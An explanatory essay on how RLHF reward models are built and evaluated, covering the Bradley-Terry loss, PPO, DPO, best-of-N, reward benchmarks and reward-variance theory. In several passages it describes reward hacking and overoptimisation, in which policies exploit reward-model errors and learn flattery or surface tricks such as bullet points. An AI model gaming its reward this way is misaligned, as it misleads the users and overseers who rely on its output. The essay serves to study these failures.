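# Why RLHF Reward Models Are Hard to Evaluate, and What This Means for Treating Alignment as Engineering

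## What is a reward model, and what does evaluating one involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for producing one, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a readable summary. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text one small piece, or "token", at a time. A language model trained only on web text tends to continue a question with more text and may never answer it. RLHF became the best-known way of turning such a model into an assistant, and it is still commonly used for alignment, which here means getting a model to act as people intend.

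RLHF depends on a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Training uses far more judgements than people could supply one at a time, so developers use the reward model's scores instead. It is hard to establish how well these scores match people's judgements, partly because of how developers build and use the reward model.

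### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work starts from. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce a starting policy. A policy in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is an answer, and the policy is the language model being trained.

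For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. One ranking produces many pairwise comparisons, six for four answers and 36 for nine. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

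People find it easier to compare answers than to mark them out of ten, and different people use marks differently. But comparisons don't show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, gives an example in which type A answers are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Type B answers are worth 10, but 60% of the time the evaluator overlooks their merit and values them at 0. A wins most comparisons, even though the evaluator values B at 4 on average.

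The reward model itself starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next token, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with the rankings they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

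P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3.0 gives about 95%.

Fitting the model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. For each pair, the quantity to be minimised (the loss) is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

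With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If the gap between the scores were 3.0, the losses would be 0.05 and 3.05, so the loss is largest when the model confidently prefers the rejected answer. Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gap between A and B at 1.0, the prediction at 73% and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores higher than an answer to a different prompt isn't necessarily better. Developers set the zero point by convention; Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so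 that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The scale does matter, because doubling every score widens the gap to 2.0 and raises the prediction to 88%.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has revisions up to November 2026, Lambert (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a useful approximation that often works well. Using it does not depend on a discovery about how people choose.

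### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to write answers that score highly, while keeping it close to where it started. The standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s. It is the average, over answers π writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. An answer ten times as likely as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3, which reduces the reward by about 2.3β.

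The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller β lets it move further to increase its reward. In early experiments without this penalty, language models often ended up producing nonsense. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The right β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If two reward models' scores are spread differently, the same β therefore restrains the policy more with one than with the other, which makes it harder to compare the reward models by training with each.

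Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it involves no further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) took N as far as 60,000 and reached a divergence of only about 10. Best-of-N can therefore select only answers that the starting policy would already write occasionally. It also uses a lot of compute, since the policy must write N answers for every reply. A related technique, rejection sampling, does this extra sampling only during training, by fine-tuning the policy on the winning answers. Meta used it for Llama 2, its 2023 model family.

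*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy itself. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. At each token, another network, the value function, estimates the reward the full answer will receive. PPO makes tokens more likely when the result exceeds the estimate and less likely when it falls short. Large updates can damage the model, so PPO limits them by clipping. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing once that ratio has passed a set limit (1.2, say) in the desired direction. The KL penalty limits the total change across updates. PPO needs a lot of hardware because, as Lambert explains, it uses four models at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a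 later method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, replaces the value function's estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

### Other sources of reward

Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of the direct methods, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. It replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting policy. This avoids a training stage and reinforcement learning, but it also removes a score that researchers could inspect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) therefore measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found overoptimisation in direct methods too.

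A generative judge is a language model that receives written instructions and two answers, and judges which answer is better. It can replace the human labeller, the reward model or both. Rubrics make the judge's task more definite by splitting quality into explicit criteria, which the judge checks one at a time before the system combines the results into a single reward. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that it also makes training depend strongly on whatever does the checking. The judge is still a stand-in for people, and many of the difficulties of evaluating reward models apply to it too.

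Rewards can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Developers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These programs check only correctness, so developers still have to decide how much weight to give clarity or brevity. Lambert distinguishes two kinds of learned verifier that fall between these checkers and preference models: outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution will end in the right answer, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

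In 2026 developers mix these sources. They use verifiable rewards for much of the training of reasoning models, and preference reward models have a smaller role than in 2022. The recipe for DeepSeek's R1, which Lambert describes as the clearest public account of how to train a reasoning model, starts with fine-tuning on filtered samples of reasoning, continues with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and uses preference reward models only in a final mixed round. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi among others, as evidence that rubrics, generative judges and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish full recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their training still uses a classic reward model. Tasks without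 a checkable answer still need a learned or prompted judge to supply the reward.

### Proxy and gold reward

The score that training optimises is a proxy reward, whatever its source, and the judgement it stands in for is the gold reward. In ordinary use, the gold reward is what people would say if asked about every answer, but asking them about every answer is impractical.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labellers by simulating them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90% of the pairs to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score throughout. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*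 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelling data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

This arrangement allows precise measurement, but it is easier than working with real human judgements. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as the better one, whereas human labellers contradict each other and themselves. The gold and proxy models were also the same sort of network, so they may share errors that people would not make. A gap between their scores is good evidence that a proxy can fail, but the size of that gap may differ from the size of the gap between a reward model and human judgement.

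### The reward model, the policy and the system

An evaluator can test the reward model alone, the policy that training produces, or the finished system in use.

Testing the reward model alone means giving it comparisons it wasn't trained on and counting how often it scores the answer labelled better above the other. That share is its accuracy, and guessing would yield 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, taking each group in turn. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on labellers whose preferences were used in training. Both figures are better than they look, because the labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench use this kind of test, which takes little compute once the labels exist because each answer needs a single pass through the model.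 But accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5, though an optimiser responds to them quite differently. The test answers are also fixed, while a policy in training soon writes answers unlike any of them.

Testing the policy means training it with the reward model and judging its answers, usually by how often evaluators prefer them to those of a baseline. For example, labellers preferred the largest version of InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. This method requires a full training run, followed by judging, for each reward model under test. Interconnects' *Evaluations*, the 2024 newsletter post that announced RewardBench, reported that one run of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, cost 5 to 15 dollars. AI2, the research institute behind RewardBench, could not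 afford human testing of every model. Best-of-N avoids the training run, but it doesn't show how reliable the reward model remains once a policy has moved far from its starting point.

Human evaluation has a drawback besides cost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that human approval is both what the reward model learns from and what evaluators measure, so errors in training and testing are correlated. If labellers tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will favour it, the policy will adopt it, and evaluators with the same tendency will record an improvement. Labellers also did not write the prompts, so they have to guess what the user wanted, and they can guess wrong in both training and testing.

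People ultimately use a system that combines the policy with standing instructions, filters, an interface and perhaps a search tool. Developers evaluate this system by monitoring it and by running A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. This is the only stage at which people use the answers for real purposes. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Evidence from deployment can settle such questions, but it arrives only after users have encountered the faults, and only a company with a product can gather much of it. It is weak evidence about harms that users do not notice, and even weaker evidence about causes, because a good filter can hide a bad policy and a badly written instruction can make a good policy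 perform poorly.

It is hard to tell from a policy's behaviour what caused it. Suppose that a trained model flatters its users and gets facts wrong. The reward model may have scored flattery above accuracy, in which case the optimiser worked as designed. Or the reward model may have ranked ordinary answers well, but a low KL penalty β let the policy move towards unusual answers for which the scores were meaningless. PPO may have been unstable. The starting policy may have written good answers so rarely that there was little to reinforce. Even if the rewards were correct in every case during training, the policy can still fail on unfamiliar prompts.

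Training records help a little in locating the fault. If the proxy reward never rose, the problem is probably the optimiser; if it rose while human ratings fell, the reward model is the more likely cause. Even then the diagnosis is uncertain, because an imperfect reward model can work well under light optimisation pressure and fail under heavy pressure. Whether to blame the model or the pressure depends on how much pressure the model was supposed to withstand. Comparing reward models with the optimiser held fixed gives a ranking that may hold only for that optimiser. A good final model is also limited evidence of a good reward model, since gentle training can leave serious faults hidden until another team trains harder against it. No single measurement settles the quality of a reward model, or of the model trained on it, which leaves the question of how the people who build them should organise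 the work.

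## Do benchmark scores predict the model that training produces?

Few teams can train a policy with every candidate reward model, so most choose one by its benchmark score. This makes sense only if higher-scoring reward models also produce better policies. Several groups have tested this since 2024 and found that scores predict results fairly well when the reward model is used for best-of-N sampling, but much less well when it is used for reinforcement learning.

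### How the benchmarks work

Ai2 released RewardBench in March 2024 and described it as the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. The accompanying paper, *RewardBench*, describes a set of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer that differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. Ai2's announcement, also titled *RewardBench*, lists four categories of prompts (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). The score is plain accuracy.

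Many of the benchmark's prompts came from tests, such as AlpacaEval, that developers already ran on finished language models. This weakens any claim that benchmark scores predict a trained model's results, because both may be measured on the same questions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer addresses the question) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing scores 25%. To keep matters of taste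 out of the labels, the team used programs to check the instruction-following answers, required two language models to agree on factual accuracy, and checked every mathematics item by hand.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, although the domains range in size from 102 prompts (ties) to 495 (focus). One ties prompt therefore affects the overall score almost five times as much as one focus prompt.

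Ties questions have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The score checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. If a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1, it passes the first check but fails the second, because red leads green by 3 while green leads brown by only 1. A policy trained on those scores would learn to prefer red to green more strongly than green to brown. Ties is the only part of the benchmark where the size of a gap counts as well as its direction.

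### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict how well reward models perform in use. In the best-of-N test, the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model with 8 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation.

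That is a strong result, but the set-up favoured it. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which reward model chose among them. A developer with a strong policy and a shortlist of good reward models should expect the benchmark to help less.

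The second test used PPO, with the same starting policy and 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Nine of the reward models had benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5, came from the same line of models as the policy, and had learned from similar prompts. PPO with any of these nine produced a policy averaging between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Three reward models that the team had deliberately trained on flipped labels produced worse policies, one of which fell to 38.0. So the benchmark could be used to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. The table shows a selection of the runs. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so numbers should only be compared within the same column.

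| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
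| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Some of the levelling-off may come from how the team reported results. For each run, they used the best checkpoint, meaning the best of the copies of the model saved during training. A reward model that let the policy improve and then deteriorate could therefore end up with the same figure as one that let it improve steadily.

### The lineage effect

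The reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not fit this pattern. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and made the best picks in the best-of-16 test. Yet PPO with the top scorer left the policy at 54.5, barely above its starting score and below the result from a reward model trained on flipped labels. Meta trained Llama Instruct and Ai2 trained Tulu from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model was evidently not enough for high benchmark scores to predict good PPO results.

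The cleanest comparison is between the first and fifth rows of the table, because those two reward models had the same data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The one that started from Llama Instruct scored 4.6 points higher on RewardBench 2, but its policy scored 5.9 points lower. A mismatch in prompts lowered policy scores less. Reward models trained only on the Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5 when PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. Other benchmarks would not have predicted the lower score of the Llama-based model's policy, since they also ranked the Llama-based reward models at or near the top.

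The experiments don't establish why this happens. Reward models slightly favour text from the model they were initialised from, so the Llama-based ones may have pushed the policy towards Llama-like text. The spread of the scores could also explain the gap, since a reward model whose scores vary little gives PPO a weaker signal at a given KL penalty. The team repeated the Llama-based runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but that is a modest change. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from only three reward models, all initialised from the same model and used to train the same policy. The drop is too large to ignore, but its size in other setups is unknown.

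Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe, meaning its preference data and training settings, rather than its checkpoint. Developers would apply the recipe to a new reward model that starts from their own policy or a close relative. In the comparison above, a developer would accept a score of 68.0 instead of 72.6 and get a much better policy. Some parts of a recipe seem to transfer. Combining the Tulu and Skywork data gave a higher average score than either alone for every starting model on which the team tried all three options, and a second pass through the data sometimes helped, although the usual practice had been to stop after one. But the published score then belongs to a model the developer will not use. The problem is smaller for best-of-N and for filtering training data. Lambert, who worked on both versions of the benchmark, told VentureBeat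 that people can use the scores for those purposes to select the best model for their domain.

### Which test data predict best

Real reward models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one is more useful than another. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model on the same preference data. They flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 proxy-gold pairs.

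To measure the harm done by a proxy, they compared a policy trained on it with a policy trained directly on the gold reward, using identical settings:

share of the gain = (J(proxy) − J(start)) / (J(gold) − J(start))

J is a policy's average gold reward. If the starting policy averages 1.0, training on the gold reward raises that to 3.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.5, then training on the proxy achieves 75% of the gain from training on the gold reward.

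Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with this outcome of 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO without a KL penalty. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the distances between items.) Policies trained on equally accurate proxies could still turn out quite differently. This was an easy test because the errors were only random label flips. Reward models in real use also differ in their data, origins and biases, so accuracy probably predicts less about them.

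A simple model shows what accuracy would reveal if errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances σ_g² and σ_n². When a policy climbs the proxy score, the part of each gain that is real is on average

σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_n²)

If the noise in the proxy reward varies as much as true quality does, half of every gain is real, and the proxy agrees with the gold reward on 75% of comparisons. Accuracy would then be enough to predict the result of optimisation. Wen and colleagues found cases that did not fit this pattern. With one gold model, best-of-N selection hardly ever reduced the gold reward, even when N was large, while with another, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but errors that an optimiser can exploit do more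 harm than random ones.

How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which answers were compared. The best predictor for best-of-N was accuracy on comparisons between middling and poor answers, while for PPO it was accuracy on comparisons between very good and middling ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, into a region where most answers are already good, so the harmful errors are those the reward model makes among good answers. A benchmark that compares right answers with obvious mistakes tests the wrong region for PPO. Malik and colleagues found a related weakness when they built their factuality questions. Reward models were worse at detecting natural errors than errors that a language model had been asked to make.

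The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.610 with results on mathematics prompts. Under PPO the correlation was only 0.145, and accuracy on every other category, including safety, was a better predictor of the mathematics results. PPO trains on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one kind can change its answers to another. Rewording the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation between accuracy and PPO results, but had less effect under best-of-N.

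Using five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised accuracy's correlation with the outcome, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. But more answers require more labelling. When the team fixed the number of comparisons labellers could make, extra answers per prompt still raised the correlation for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers from the policy about to be trained. With these on-policy answers, the correlation for PPO was 0.648, slightly above the 0.610 from RewardBench's own mixture, but for best-of-N it fell from 0.753 to 0.644. They concluded that on-policy answers may be unnecessary. This is in some tension with the lineage effect, where the match between reward model and policy mattered more than the score.

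The two studies varied different things, however. Wen and colleagues started all ten of their reward models from the same model as the policy, so none was mismatched. In the best-of-16 test, where the starting policy wrote every answer, Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models picked better answers than the other fourteen reward models did. The problem seems to have arisen during PPO, so a test on answers from the starting policy would probably have missed it.

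### Tests against people's votes

Both studies measured success with automatic tests or a simulated gold reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 answers from a single model, so that a reward model has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones written in much the same style.

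The team calculated 12 metrics. Seven compare the reward model with the human votes. These include accuracy, agreement with the voters' overall ranking of 20 language models, and measures of overconfidence. The other five use the checkable answers, and include accuracy and how good the selected answer is as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested which metrics predict the quality of the trained model, using nine popular reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a training pair, and the rejected answer was drawn at random from the ranking. Each reward model's pairs were used to train one policy with DPO. The nine policies then went on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models for comparison, and collected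 12,190 votes in six days.

The policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on Arena's rating scale, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the unmodified Llama model's 1178, though the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a higher-rated policy than the 20-billion version from the same family.

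Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best. Agreement with the overall ranking of language models predicted almost nothing, perhaps because a reward model can get the ranking right on average while misjudging many individual answers, and training relies on its scores for individual answers. Looking at a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation for accuracy to as much as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

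Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of metric and category against the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlations are partly due to luck. DPO on a fixed set of answers optimizes less strongly against the reward model than PPO does, so the ranking of metrics could change under stronger optimization, as the team acknowledges. Real users judged the results, a major strength that almost no other study of reward models shares.

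*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs of answers across 49 everyday situations, labeled by GPT-4. Its scores correlated positively with best-of-5 results on outside tests, and questions that asked for the best of several answers generally predicted those results better than pairs did. RewardBench again predicted poorly. The team did not test PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable. Benchmarks of personal taste are weaker predictors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores had Spearman correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and that the correlations for the two older benchmarks it tested were closer to zero.

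Generative judges, which write out their reasoning before they choose an answer, have the same problem. Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks were within a point of each other. Reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B as the judge steadily improved a policy. With RRM-32B, the reward also kept rising, but the policy's results on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. On pairs from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B gave a wrong reason for 20% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B for 37%. For instance, a judge might prefer a comforting reply because it has bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points without the comfort. The percentages partly reflect the opinions of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference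 reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

### Contamination and saturation

A public benchmark also becomes less informative with age. Its questions can leak into training data (contamination), and scores can bunch near the top (saturation). The first RewardBench shows signs of both. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) recounts that Skywork, which publishes a widely used series of open reward models, found that 4,957 of its training pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts and removed them for its next release. It also lists a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with training data related to Skywork's, that scored 95.0 on RewardBench.

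Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated more strongly among reward models they had trained themselves than among other developers' models. This suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

Leading models now score much higher on RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that varies the style and length of answers to prompts from RewardBench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averages 64.7 and scores 49.3 on the hard questions, where chance is 50. A successor of the same size, trained on 40 million preference pairs, averages 96.0. Part of the improvement is probably genuine. A version trained without the extra data scores 92.8 on RM-Bench and also has the highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues report, 84.1, on prompts that mostly do not come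 from older tests.

Reward models still have room to improve on RewardBench 2, though not in every domain. One model scored 98.4 on focus and 66.3 on precise instruction following. Lai and colleagues used an easier version, with two answers to choose between instead of four, and most models already scored close to 90% on it.

Researchers usually keep test questions from leaking into training data by using new ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks that appeared in the month before the release of the model it builds on. Frick and colleagues can refresh their human-preference set with new Chatbot Arena votes at any time. However, new questions cannot make accuracy a better predictor of the model PPO will produce.

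### Predicting a training run from earlier runs

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tries to predict the trained policy itself, without a benchmark. It uses policies already trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, each for a different reward.

The method uses a known property of the KL-penalised objective. In theory, the best policy for a reward r multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. These log-ratios therefore add up just as rewards do. If a new reward is 0.7 times a helpfulness reward plus 0.3 times a brevity reward, the best policy for it is

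log π_new = log π₀ + 0.7 (log π_help − log π₀) + 0.3 (log π_brief − log π₀) + constant

where π₀ is the starting policy. In most cases nobody knows the weights. The team scores a small set of sample answers with the new reward and uses regression to find the weights with which the existing policies' log-ratios best reproduce the scores. On samples held back from the regression, they then check how much of the variation in the new reward the log-ratios explain, which they call coverage. To generate text, they combine the policies' next-token probabilities with the same weights, and no new training takes place.

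A new reward is seldom an exact mixture of old ones, but the policies varied less than their rewards. Across 20 policies that the team had trained on programmed rewards such as readability and formality, the log-ratios varied along about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Combining old policies can therefore match a new policy even when no mixture of the old rewards matches the new reward.

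For mixtures of learned reward models, the predicted policies achieved between 78% and 108% of the gain in reward that actual training produced. In a more practical test, the team used policies trained on five small Skywork reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter one. The predicted policy matched the real policy's gain and was closer to the real policy than a second training run with the same reward model was. Policies for rewards that were not mixtures were harder to predict, but coverage helped identify which predictions were likely to fail. A prediction failed if it neither recovered half of the gain nor ended up closer to the real policy than the starting model was. This happened for 3 of the 23 predictions with good coverage and 15 of the 27 with poor coverage.

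PoEM has an advantage over general benchmarks because it makes its prediction for a particular starting model and reward. It also yields a policy whose answers people can read before starting a training run. But it needs policies already trained from the same starting model, and most of the experiments used a policy of only 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than a commercial assistant. It predicts gains in the proxy reward, so someone still has to judge whether the answers are good. The sample answers may also contain no example of a rare trick that earns a high score. The policy could learn to exploit that trick in real training, and the forecast would miss it even with high coverage.

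## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse model?

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Other theoretical work shows that once training has moved a policy far from its starting point, errors too rare to affect a test score can decide the outcome of training.

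### The spread of the scores

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, all equally likely, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Gold reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 1 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Middling answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Worst answer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| First gradient step on the best answer | | 0.0033 | 0.211 |

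Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, change an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the policy's average. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient for the logit of answer y is then

π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

Under model A the average score is 0.50, so the gradient for the best answer is 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.0033. Under model B the average is 0.367 and the gradient is 1/3 × 0.633, or 0.211. Model B also wrongly pushes the middling answer down harder than the worst one, but the first step still raises the average gold reward 45 times as fast under B as under A.

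Without a KL penalty, both reward models eventually produce a policy that nearly always writes the best answer, though training takes longer with A. With a penalty, more training doesn't remove the difference. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy for model A writes the best answer only 37% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for B.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It is about 0.00007 for model A and 0.20 for model B. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

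time ≥ C / V^(1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Because of the cube root, a thousandfold cut in V makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. It holds because low variance shrinks the gradient of a softmax policy and limits how fast that gradient can grow, so training cannot start slowly and then quickly speed up.

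The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The constant C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

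For any starting policy with one logit per answer, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the gold reward rise arbitrarily slowly. It orders all the answers correctly but gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Another reward model gets almost every pair wrong but still trains the same policy quickly, because it scores one excellent answer far above the rest. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%. The starting policy must already write the excellent answer occasionally for training to reinforce it. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful.

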